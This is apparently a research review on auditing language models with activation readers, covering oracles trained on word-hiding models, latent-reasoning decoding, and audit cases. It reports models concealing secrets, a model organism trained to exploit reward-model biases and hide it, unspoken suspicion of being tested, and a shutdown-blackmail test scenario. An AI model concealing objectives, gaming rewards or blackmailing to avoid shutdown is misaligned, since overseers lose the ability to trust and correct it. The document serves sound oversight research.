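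Giving the oracle a list of possible answers also made it more accurate. Most of its wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words, and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". On those same samples, the oracle picked the right word from the list a third to half of the time, so it had evidently got more from the activation than its written answer showed. However, an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, and has to use the probability or agreement scores to decide which answers to check first.

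### When an oracle learns to ignore a secret

Confidence scores do not help if the oracle has learned to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training a dedicated oracle for each suspicious model, to adapt it to that model's activations, can backfire.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the word-hiding models. The oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word, and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still name "moon", even from a model that was hiding both words.

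A simple classifier could find the word in the oracle's own activations far more often than chance, but the later layers ranked it low among possible outputs. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of fine-tuning from six of the oracle's middle layers, the word became more probable again.

A plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the right answer was. Since it never helped distinguish one answer from another, the oracle may have learned to ignore it. An oracle might miss a real hidden objective for the same reason if the objective always affects the model's activations.

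The evidence so far covers one model and five words. With models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, an auditor who gets no answer from a dedicated oracle should also try one trained on the original model, because the dedicated oracle's training may be why it fails to answer.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

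A true explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers help with such predictions when the behaviour is ordinary rather than planted. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

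CHIVE is a system in which a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses and runs experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

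Experiments like this produce questions with known answers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the shift was at most 15. Opus either predicted from the transcript alone or could also use a tool that reads activations up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders (which break an activation down into a list of labelled features).

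None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This didn't change when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings. The tools improved some of Opus's answers but made about as many worse.

The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. A language model found an explicit statement of cause and effect in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the programming example, a description might mention the names of the inputs and the range of numbers, but Opus already had both in the transcript.

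This also helps explain why the same tools do well on secret-word tests. A secret word is easy to notice because it appears in the descriptions but nowhere in the conversation. When behaviour depends on something in the prompt, no such word stands out, and the auditor has to work out which of many visible details mattered. Finding planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that a reader can explain ordinary behaviour.

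Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have privileged access to the causes of their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own responses and each other's. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data.

The experiment allowed the tools only to read activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and an auditor with access to the model could make that edit. Tools that read activations would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for instance when a model may have changed its behaviour because it internally represented the prompt as a likely test. They might do better there,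 but nobody can measure this without a known answer.

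## Tests on models that reason in vectors

In most of the experiments so far, the models read and wrote ordinary text, so an auditor could check descriptions of their activations against that text. A latent reasoning model does its intermediate steps in vectors, so it leaves no written reasoning to check the descriptions against.

### How the models work

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a latent reasoning model called Coconut. Instead of picking a token, it uses the final hidden state $h_t$ directly as the next input vector:

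$$e_{t+1} = h_t$$

Special markers tell the model when to start and stop producing these latent thoughts.

Coconut first trains on problems with full written solutions. In each later stage, one or two latent thoughts replace the next written step, starting with the first, until only the answer is left in words. The training loss counts only the remaining text, so a latent thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to resemble the step it replaced.

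CODI, a later design, trains one model to solve each problem both in writing and with six latent thoughts. Training moves the hidden state that produces the latent version's answer closer to the matching state in the written version. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small network before feeding it back into the model.

Depth-recurrent models run the same block of layers several times at each token position before they pick a token:

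$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)})$$

where $f$ is the block and $r$ counts the repetitions. The extra computation adds depth at a position but no new positions. In Coconut and CODI, each latent thought takes up a position of its own, and later positions can attend to it.

The original Coconut used GPT-2. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, it got 34.1% right, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately and 42.9% for one that wrote out its steps. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues created, it got 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for the model that wrote out its steps.

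### One problem in words and in vectors

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example of what latent thoughts can look like when decoding goes well. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. The task is to find how long she spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

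A Coconut version of GPT-2 answered 70 without writing any of this. The table shows some of the tokens that scored highest when Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector.

| Vector | Tokens near the top | Matching part of the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | a separator, 3, 10 | The inputs to 10 × 3 |
| Thought 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Thought 3 | an end marker | None |
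| Thought 4 | a separator, 5, 8 | The inputs to 5 × 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Thought 6 | a separator, 30 | An input to 30 + 40 |
| Last state before the answer | 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found multiplication or addition signs in any of their models' latent thoughts, so a reader has to infer the operations from the numbers.

### Whether the model needs its latent thoughts

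Decoded steps explain an answer only if the model used them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore began by checking how many latent thoughts their models needed. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent thoughts, on three datasets. One is GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K. The others, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, contain questions about invented categories, with statements such as "Every yerpus is a yimpus". ProsQA has more chains of statements that don't lead to the answer.

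The researchers stopped each model's reasoning after zero to five thoughts and forced it to answer. They then worked out how much of the full reasoning the model needed before its answer stopped changing. A model whose answer settled after three of six thoughts would score 50%. For models that reason in writing, they removed whole written steps instead. The table shows the average percentages.

| Base model and dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
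|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer without latent thoughts as with them. A model can also solve every PrOntoQA problem with a shortcut, by moving at each branch to the category that the question mentions most often.

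The latent models may have done well on the puzzles because they had learned from written solutions, while the models trained to answer immediately had seen only questions and answers. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts. On both sets of puzzles, accuracy with latent thoughts was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy without them.

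Even on arithmetic, the latent thoughts changed these combined models' accuracy by only −2.4 to +5.9 points. But training a model to answer directly can make it less dependent on its latent thoughts. The models trained only for latent reasoning did depend on some of their latent thoughts for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe used those models and the arithmetic dataset for their decoding tests.

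### Looking for known steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe had at least one correct step-by-step solution for each of 1,194 arithmetic problems. They applied the logit lens to each latent thought and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. A program then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers in each step appeared in the right order.

For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the program found the original solution for 54% of the problems the model got right. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take input numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models stored their intermediate results but mostly not the inputs. For them, the program found a solution for 65% to 71% of correctly answered problems when it could use numbers from the question, and for 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

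The test is easy for short problems. When the program can take numbers from the question, it has only one number left to find in a two-step problem that the model answered correctly. With Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems. With CODI on GPT-2, it fell from 85% to 20%.

However, the high rates are not just a result of looking at many tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions taken from other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. Some of the program's failures also came from harmless differences between the model's steps and the written solution. In one problem the model had combined two steps, and in another it seemed to store 30% as "30" where the written solution had "30/100".

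When the models answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one such problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The correct steps to find the starting amount are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut's latent thoughts contained the 40, and 60 was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the answer position. But the model answered 140, the highest-scoring token, apparently because it added the allowance instead of subtracting it. An auditor who already knew the right solution could find it in the vectors and miss the calculation that produced the wrong answer.

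### Finding steps without a solution

An auditor often won't have a correct solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method starts from the highest-scoring whole number in each latent thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the decoded number changes as it would under each calculation.

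In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find the total. A CODI model's third latent thought decodes as 17. The model could have computed this as 22 − 5 or as 5 + 22 − 10, since the question also contains a 10.

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
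| None | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits every row. The method then finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, and joins the steps into a complete solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such checks for each step, on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a complete verified solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one check, 84% if two and 67% if all three. The one-check standard is weak because even 5 + 22 − 10 would pass it.

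Verified solutions were much rarer for incorrect answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for the same model. An auditor could therefore treat a missing verified solution as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say in summary that the method works for most correct answers and a minority of incorrect ones, but this varies by model. Coconut's rate on correct answers was up to 49 points lower with Llama than with GPT-2, so the Llama rate was below half for at least one of the three standards.

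The checks intervene on the question, not on the latent thoughts. They show that a vector tracks Izzy's medals, but the model might still work out its answer from the question without using that vector.

### Changing the thoughts themselves

Overwriting a latent vector tests whether the answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe an earlier experiment on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B, using problems with two intermediate results, which the model stored in its third and fifth latent vectors. Accuracy stayed the same when the experimenters replaced either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result, but fell when the average came from problems with a different result.

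Replacing the fifth vector also made the model give the answer that fitted the new number far more often than inserting a random vector did. Many answers did not change, probably because the question still contained the original numbers. When the experimenters blurred those numbers by averaging activations over many versions of the problem, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The intermediate results in the vectors therefore affect the answer, but the model also takes much of its information from the question.

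In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) replaced all of a model's latent thoughts at once with those from a run on an altered version of the same problem. Suppose the original problem says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21. If the altered version makes Ann 8, the answer is 19. A model that relies on its latent thoughts should answer 19 when it is given the original problem with the thoughts from the altered one.

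Over 824 such pairs, the answer followed the inserted thoughts 32% of the time for CODI and 7% for Coconut, both on Llama-3.2-1B. A model that reasons in writing followed inserted steps 97% of the time. Some of the inserted thoughts were already wrong, which lowers the latent models' scores. On pairs where the model could solve both versions unaided, the rates were 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut.

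Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues removed the latent thoughts from several versions of GPT-2 in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). One of them, the pause model, follows Coconut's training schedule but never feeds a hidden state back. It receives the same learned tokens for every problem in place of latent thoughts. The table shows accuracy with and without the thoughts (or pause tokens).

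| Model | Arithmetic, with and without (%) | ProsQA, with and without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 and 7.7 | 98.0 and 97.8 |
| Coconut, training stages partly mixed | 30.8 and 39.1 | 96.0 and 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 and 25.6 | 80.0 and 80.0 |
| Pause model | 26.4 and 21.4 | 95.4 and 95.6 |

Coconut and CODI clearly need their latent thoughts for arithmetic, but not for ProsQA. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so how much a model relies on them depends on the details of its training.

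The pause model is also a useful check on the logit lens. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results in the pause model's states more often than in CODI's. The model may have computed these results, since it can calculate at a pause token too. But finding them does not show that a model reasons by passing vectors from step to step.

They also found that sorting latent thoughts into "used" and "unused" is too crude, because a vector can evidently have the capacity to affect an answer without doing so in normal use. On ProsQA, they located a few directions in the latent thoughts to which Coconut's error was especially sensitive. Greatly amplifying the thoughts along those directions changed the model's answers more often than amplifying them along random directions, even though removing the thoughts had changed almost nothing.

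Training may weaken the link between thoughts and answers. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama through training and found that answers responded less to counterfactual changes once the reasoning became fully latent.

### A more optimistic study of larger models

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, extended the work to models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. Part of their evidence is correlational. They trained a linear map from averaged latent thoughts to a model's hidden states at the end of each written step. The mapped vectors' cosine similarity to those states was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped vectors. The logit lens's top token also matched the written step 38% of the time.

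Their interventions support a weaker conclusion. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits to an early thought, made to favour a chosen answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1%. This shows that the thought can influence the output, but it doesn't show what the thought normally represents. When Chang and colleagues moved a complete set of latent thoughts from one problem to another, 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning.

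The latent transplants almost never changed the answer, though they pushed the output towards the other problem's answer more often than the written ones did (48.3% against 30.0%). Chang and colleagues emphasize this difference and call it the transfer of a plan, but any such plan can't have much influence on the answer. Edits based on their analysis raised accuracy on every arithmetic test they ran, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the patterns they found have some practical use.

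The evidence on depth-recurrent models is thinner, and the two studies that Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarize are both correlational. Geiping and colleagues found that hidden states follow distinct geometric patterns as the layers repeat. Lu and colleagues applied versions of the logit lens to the same model and found neither a sequence of steps like those in written reasoning nor a gradual refinement of the answer. The results also became less meaningful with depth. This may reflect a limit of the lens, which also fails on the middle layers of some ordinary models.

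### When one sentence leaves out a path

Even a perfect reader might find no single sentence that matches a latent thought, because one vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, 2026) proved that a model can follow several chains of reasoning in parallel this way. One of their constructions solves the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

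Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 5. After the 3, the running total is either 0 (if we leave it out) or 3 (if we include it). A model that writes "the total is 3" keeps only one of these totals, and adding 5 gives 8, which misses the target, whereas a latent model can pass on both. In a toy space where (1, 0) represents a total of 0 and (0, 1) a total of 3, its latent thought might be (0.4, 0.6).

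| Path | Weight in the vector | Total after adding 5 | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 3 | 0.4 | 5 | Yes |
| Include the 3 | 0.6 | 8 | No |

A reader that reports only the strongest candidate would decode this thought as "the total is 3". That is true of one path, but the solution comes from the other, so an auditor would see an answer that doesn't seem to follow from the decoded total. A better reader could write "the total is 0 or 3", but ten numbers can have 1,024 different totals, too many for a short description to list. The vector has limits too, and in Gozeten and colleagues' experiments, the best number of parallel paths depended on the width of the vectors.

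Hao and colleagues believed that Coconut had learned to search in this way. In one ProsQA puzzle, they made the model continue in words after one latent thought. It gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus" and spread the rest over other options. After two latent thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. It seemed to have considered several branches at once before choosing one.

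Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the pause model, which cannot pass candidates forward in a latent thought. Since Coconut also solves ProsQA about as well with no latent thoughts, the pattern is poor evidence that it searches with them. Aswal and colleagues also found little sign that a single thought held several intermediate results when the models did arithmetic. Parallel reasoning in one vector is possible in theory, but these experiments do not show that Coconut does it.

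### Training latent thoughts to be readable

Methods for reading ordinary activations have not yet worked well on latent thoughts. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal write-up, describes training a version of an activation oracle on the latent thoughts of a CODI model. The oracle's descriptions were mostly coherent but wrong. When asked what the model was thinking about, it gave the final answer, 72. The author suspects the training tasks caused this, since they all involved the final answer and so taught the oracle little else.

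Ouali and colleagues instead designed latent thoughts that come with a decoder, in a model called FLaRe. They trained an encoder to turn a short symbolic solution, such as "9 × 2 = 18, 18 + 3 = 21", into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder to turn the vectors back into the solution. They then trained a reasoning model to produce such vectors for a new question by refining random noise in 20 steps. The model answers from the question and the finished vectors. A user can run the decoder on the same vectors to see the working.

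The table compares FLaRe with other methods on GSM8K, using Llama-3.2-1B. "Steps decoded" is the share of questions for which all intermediate results of the reference solution could be read in order. The last column is the share of answers that followed inserted thoughts, on pairs where the model could solve both versions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Steps decoded (%) | Answers that follow inserted thoughts (%) |
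|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 62.5 | | 99.9 |
| Coconut | 36.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 55.3 | 46.0 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 59.1 | 48.6 | 76.1 |

FLaRe is 3.4 points less accurate than written reasoning, and 7.2 points less accurate on the three-billion-parameter Llama. It did better than CODI, but its training also used extra solutions and, in the second stage, 100,000 extra questions. The comparison of decoded steps also favours FLaRe, because it has a dedicated decoder, while Ouali and colleagues read the other models using only the logit lens's top token.

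The second stage trains FLaRe on questions with known answers. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% but made the answers less dependent on the latent thoughts. When Ouali and colleagues replaced the thoughts with those from an unrelated question, accuracy fell to 5.9% for the first-stage model and 21.6% for the second-stage model, which could more often ignore the wrong thoughts and answer from the question. The second-stage model is therefore more robust, but its decoded working is a less reliable guide to how it got its answer.

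The decoder can also make the reasoning look better than it was. After the second stage, 62.6% of the decoded solutions ended in the right answer, while the model's own answers were right 59.1% of the time. The decoder is a three-billion-parameter language model that writes one token at a time, and Ouali and colleagues note that it can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. For some questions, an auditor would therefore read correct working next to the model's wrong answer.

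In an earlier comparison, the reasoning model was less accurate when the vectors encoded solutions more exactly. With a code of 32 vectors, the decoder reproduced 99.4% of encoded solutions word for word, but the reasoning model's accuracy was 25.4%. With a code of eight, the decoder reproduced 96.8% and the reasoning model's accuracy was 47.1%. The model has to generate every detail that the code preserves, and a more detailed code is harder to generate from a question.

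*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) uses one model both to reason in vectors and to explain them in text, and tests it on questions about images. GPT-4o rated how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the final answer, from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was correct and 0.26 when it was wrong. The paper treats this difference as evidence of faithfulness. The evidence is weak because reasoning can agree with an answer without having produced it. Easy questions may also make both a correct answer and matching reasoning more likely.

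*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces continuous latent thoughts with tokens from a fixed set, partly to make the thoughts easier to inspect. This rules out arbitrary blends like those in the subset sum example. But the tokens are not words, so someone still has to find out what each one means.

### From school arithmetic to frontier models

These experiments used models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and those that decoded complete solutions used models with about a billion or fewer. Most of the problems were school arithmetic with a few steps, far easier than the problems frontier models can solve. Coconut's recovery rate on GPT-2 had already fallen to 38% at five steps. Nobody can tell from these results how much an auditor could recover from thousands of latent thoughts.

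Arithmetic also suits the logit lens unusually well, because an intermediate result such as 40 is often a single token and it is usually clear which steps are correct. A model's suspicion that the user is running a test is harder to decode and check, because no single token stands for it and an auditor could not verify it by changing one number in the question.

The training may matter more than the size of the model. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which pushes them to store the same intermediate results a person would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. Aswal and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that latent reasoning can become unstable when scaled up, with the vectors growing more alike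 and drifting away from the vocabulary's vectors. That would make them harder to read as words.

The interventions should carry over better than the decoding methods because they work on any model whose vectors an auditor can change. The auditor can remove latent thoughts, or swap them between two versions of a question, without understanding them. If the answer stays the same, the auditor has little reason to trust an explanation based on those thoughts, even if it sounds sensible.

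## Case reports and trials from model audits

A developer auditing a new model usually doesn't know in advance what there is to find. Anthropic has published several accounts of using NLAs to audit models shortly before release. An early one is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February. Anthropic then called its reader an "activation oracle", although the reader wrote free-form descriptions and did not answer questions.

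### Unexplained replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions already mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the obvious cue, "vodka". A hidden state contains nothing from later positions, so if the description was right, the model had picked up on something earlier. At the word "sitting", the description suggested broken English, probably translated from Russian.

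The researchers compared this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation down into a small number of recurring components called features. An SAE learns a long list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector and almost all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. In a toy example where $b$ is zero, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8), and training favours the answer with a single feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest and the words it makes more likely. On the vodka message, a feature that promotes "Russia" and "Moscow" also became active at "next".

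When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also followed five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight oddities in the English. They later found training examples of this kind.

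This is the best supported of Anthropic's cases because the training examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. However, a Russian answer to an English prompt might have led someone to look for mismatched data without reading any activations. Retraining the model without the examples would be the best test of whether they caused the language switches.

### A rigged tool

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also told it to report results accurately. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

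The researchers used an attribution graph to find out where 491 came from. This is a diagram that links features at different tokens to one another and to the model's next word, with an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the next. A simple estimate multiplies a feature's strength by the effect, per unit, of a small increase in it. Suppose an "ends in 91" feature has a strength of 2 and each extra unit raises the score of 491 by 1.5, so it contributes 3. An "ends in 92" feature has a strength of 3, but each extra unit raises the score of 492 by only 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. The model therefore writes 491.

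The real graph had the same two competing features. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and its answer drew more on that earlier result than on the tool's output.

The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. Yet in one description of the token after "491", the assistant was about to complete a deceptive response. An auditor who read only that description could have accused the model of lying.

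It is less clear how much the NLA contributed to solving the case. In February, Anthropic credited the attribution graph with the explanation and reported using the reader only on the tokens after the answer. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the explanation as a hypothesis from the NLA that the graph then supported. The two methods support the same explanation, but the case doesn't show that the NLA alone would have led anyone to it.

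### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it might also have suspicions it doesn't write down. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript of this scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a constructed scenario meant to manipulate the model.

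To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe each one. An automatic grader checked the descriptions for references to a test, and one reference was enough to count the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

Counting a transcript on the basis of one description makes the measure sensitive to errors. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of one another, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

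$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

This is about 5% if the NLA makes the mistake at one token in 1,000, and about 40% at one in 100. The results therefore mean little without a comparison with ordinary use.

The measure counted two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA's output probably reflected their subject matter. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same research, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

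The 4% noise estimate comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. The rates of 16% and 26% are harder to explain as noise. But some descriptions of the SWE-bench transcripts mentioned the benchmark by name, and a reader that recovered enough of the problem's text might recognize the benchmark even if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such an inference is less likely for an NLA than for a model that reads the whole transcript, because the NLA receives only one activation at a time.

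Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers changed how likely it was to suspect this and looked for a matching change in the measure. In one check, they computed a vector as the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also reanalysed nine evaluations from the original audit. Six showed almost no awareness initially, and on the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the measured awareness and the suspicion the model expressed in writing.

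This shows that the NLA responds to the vector, but its output might mention testing whenever that vector is present, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Another check avoids this problem by changing only the prompts. Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

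The rewriting also removed wording that a reader could recognize as an exam question. The result could mean that the model became less suspicious, or only that the NLA recovers the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

On the blackmail test, the measure found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Sampling may explain part of the gap, because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them. If the suspicion were readable at 20 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about 28% of the time. Sampling can't explain the whole gap, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not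 mention it either.

If a thought does not appear in the descriptions, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not have it. This also weakens the conclusion in the 491 case, which is based partly on the descriptions not mentioning deception before the answer.

The rate may depend heavily on the method's details. In February, Anthropic reported very high rates of unspoken awareness on the blackmail test, also from 50 tokens per transcript but with an earlier version of the reader. To test whether awareness affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, and blackmail stayed close to zero. In a broader set of simulated conversations, suppressing one of these representations made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse. That could mean Opus 4.6 behaves somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also suggests that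 wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also wonder about this in real use.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled trial on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model organism from Anthropic's earlier work on auditing. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

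The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. The table shows how the NLA and the SAE affected the success rate.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
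|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining documents only | No improvement, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The figures in the top row come from Anthropic's summary. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and found descriptions of the response that mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found, so it mainly helped explain them.

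Auditors that could search only the pretraining documents did better than those that could search all the data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, while the auditors with all the data assumed that the problem came from a later stage of training and mostly searched there.

The NLA's success depended on reading the right layer. The researchers trained it on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, the study's auditor failed in at least 85% of runs without training data.

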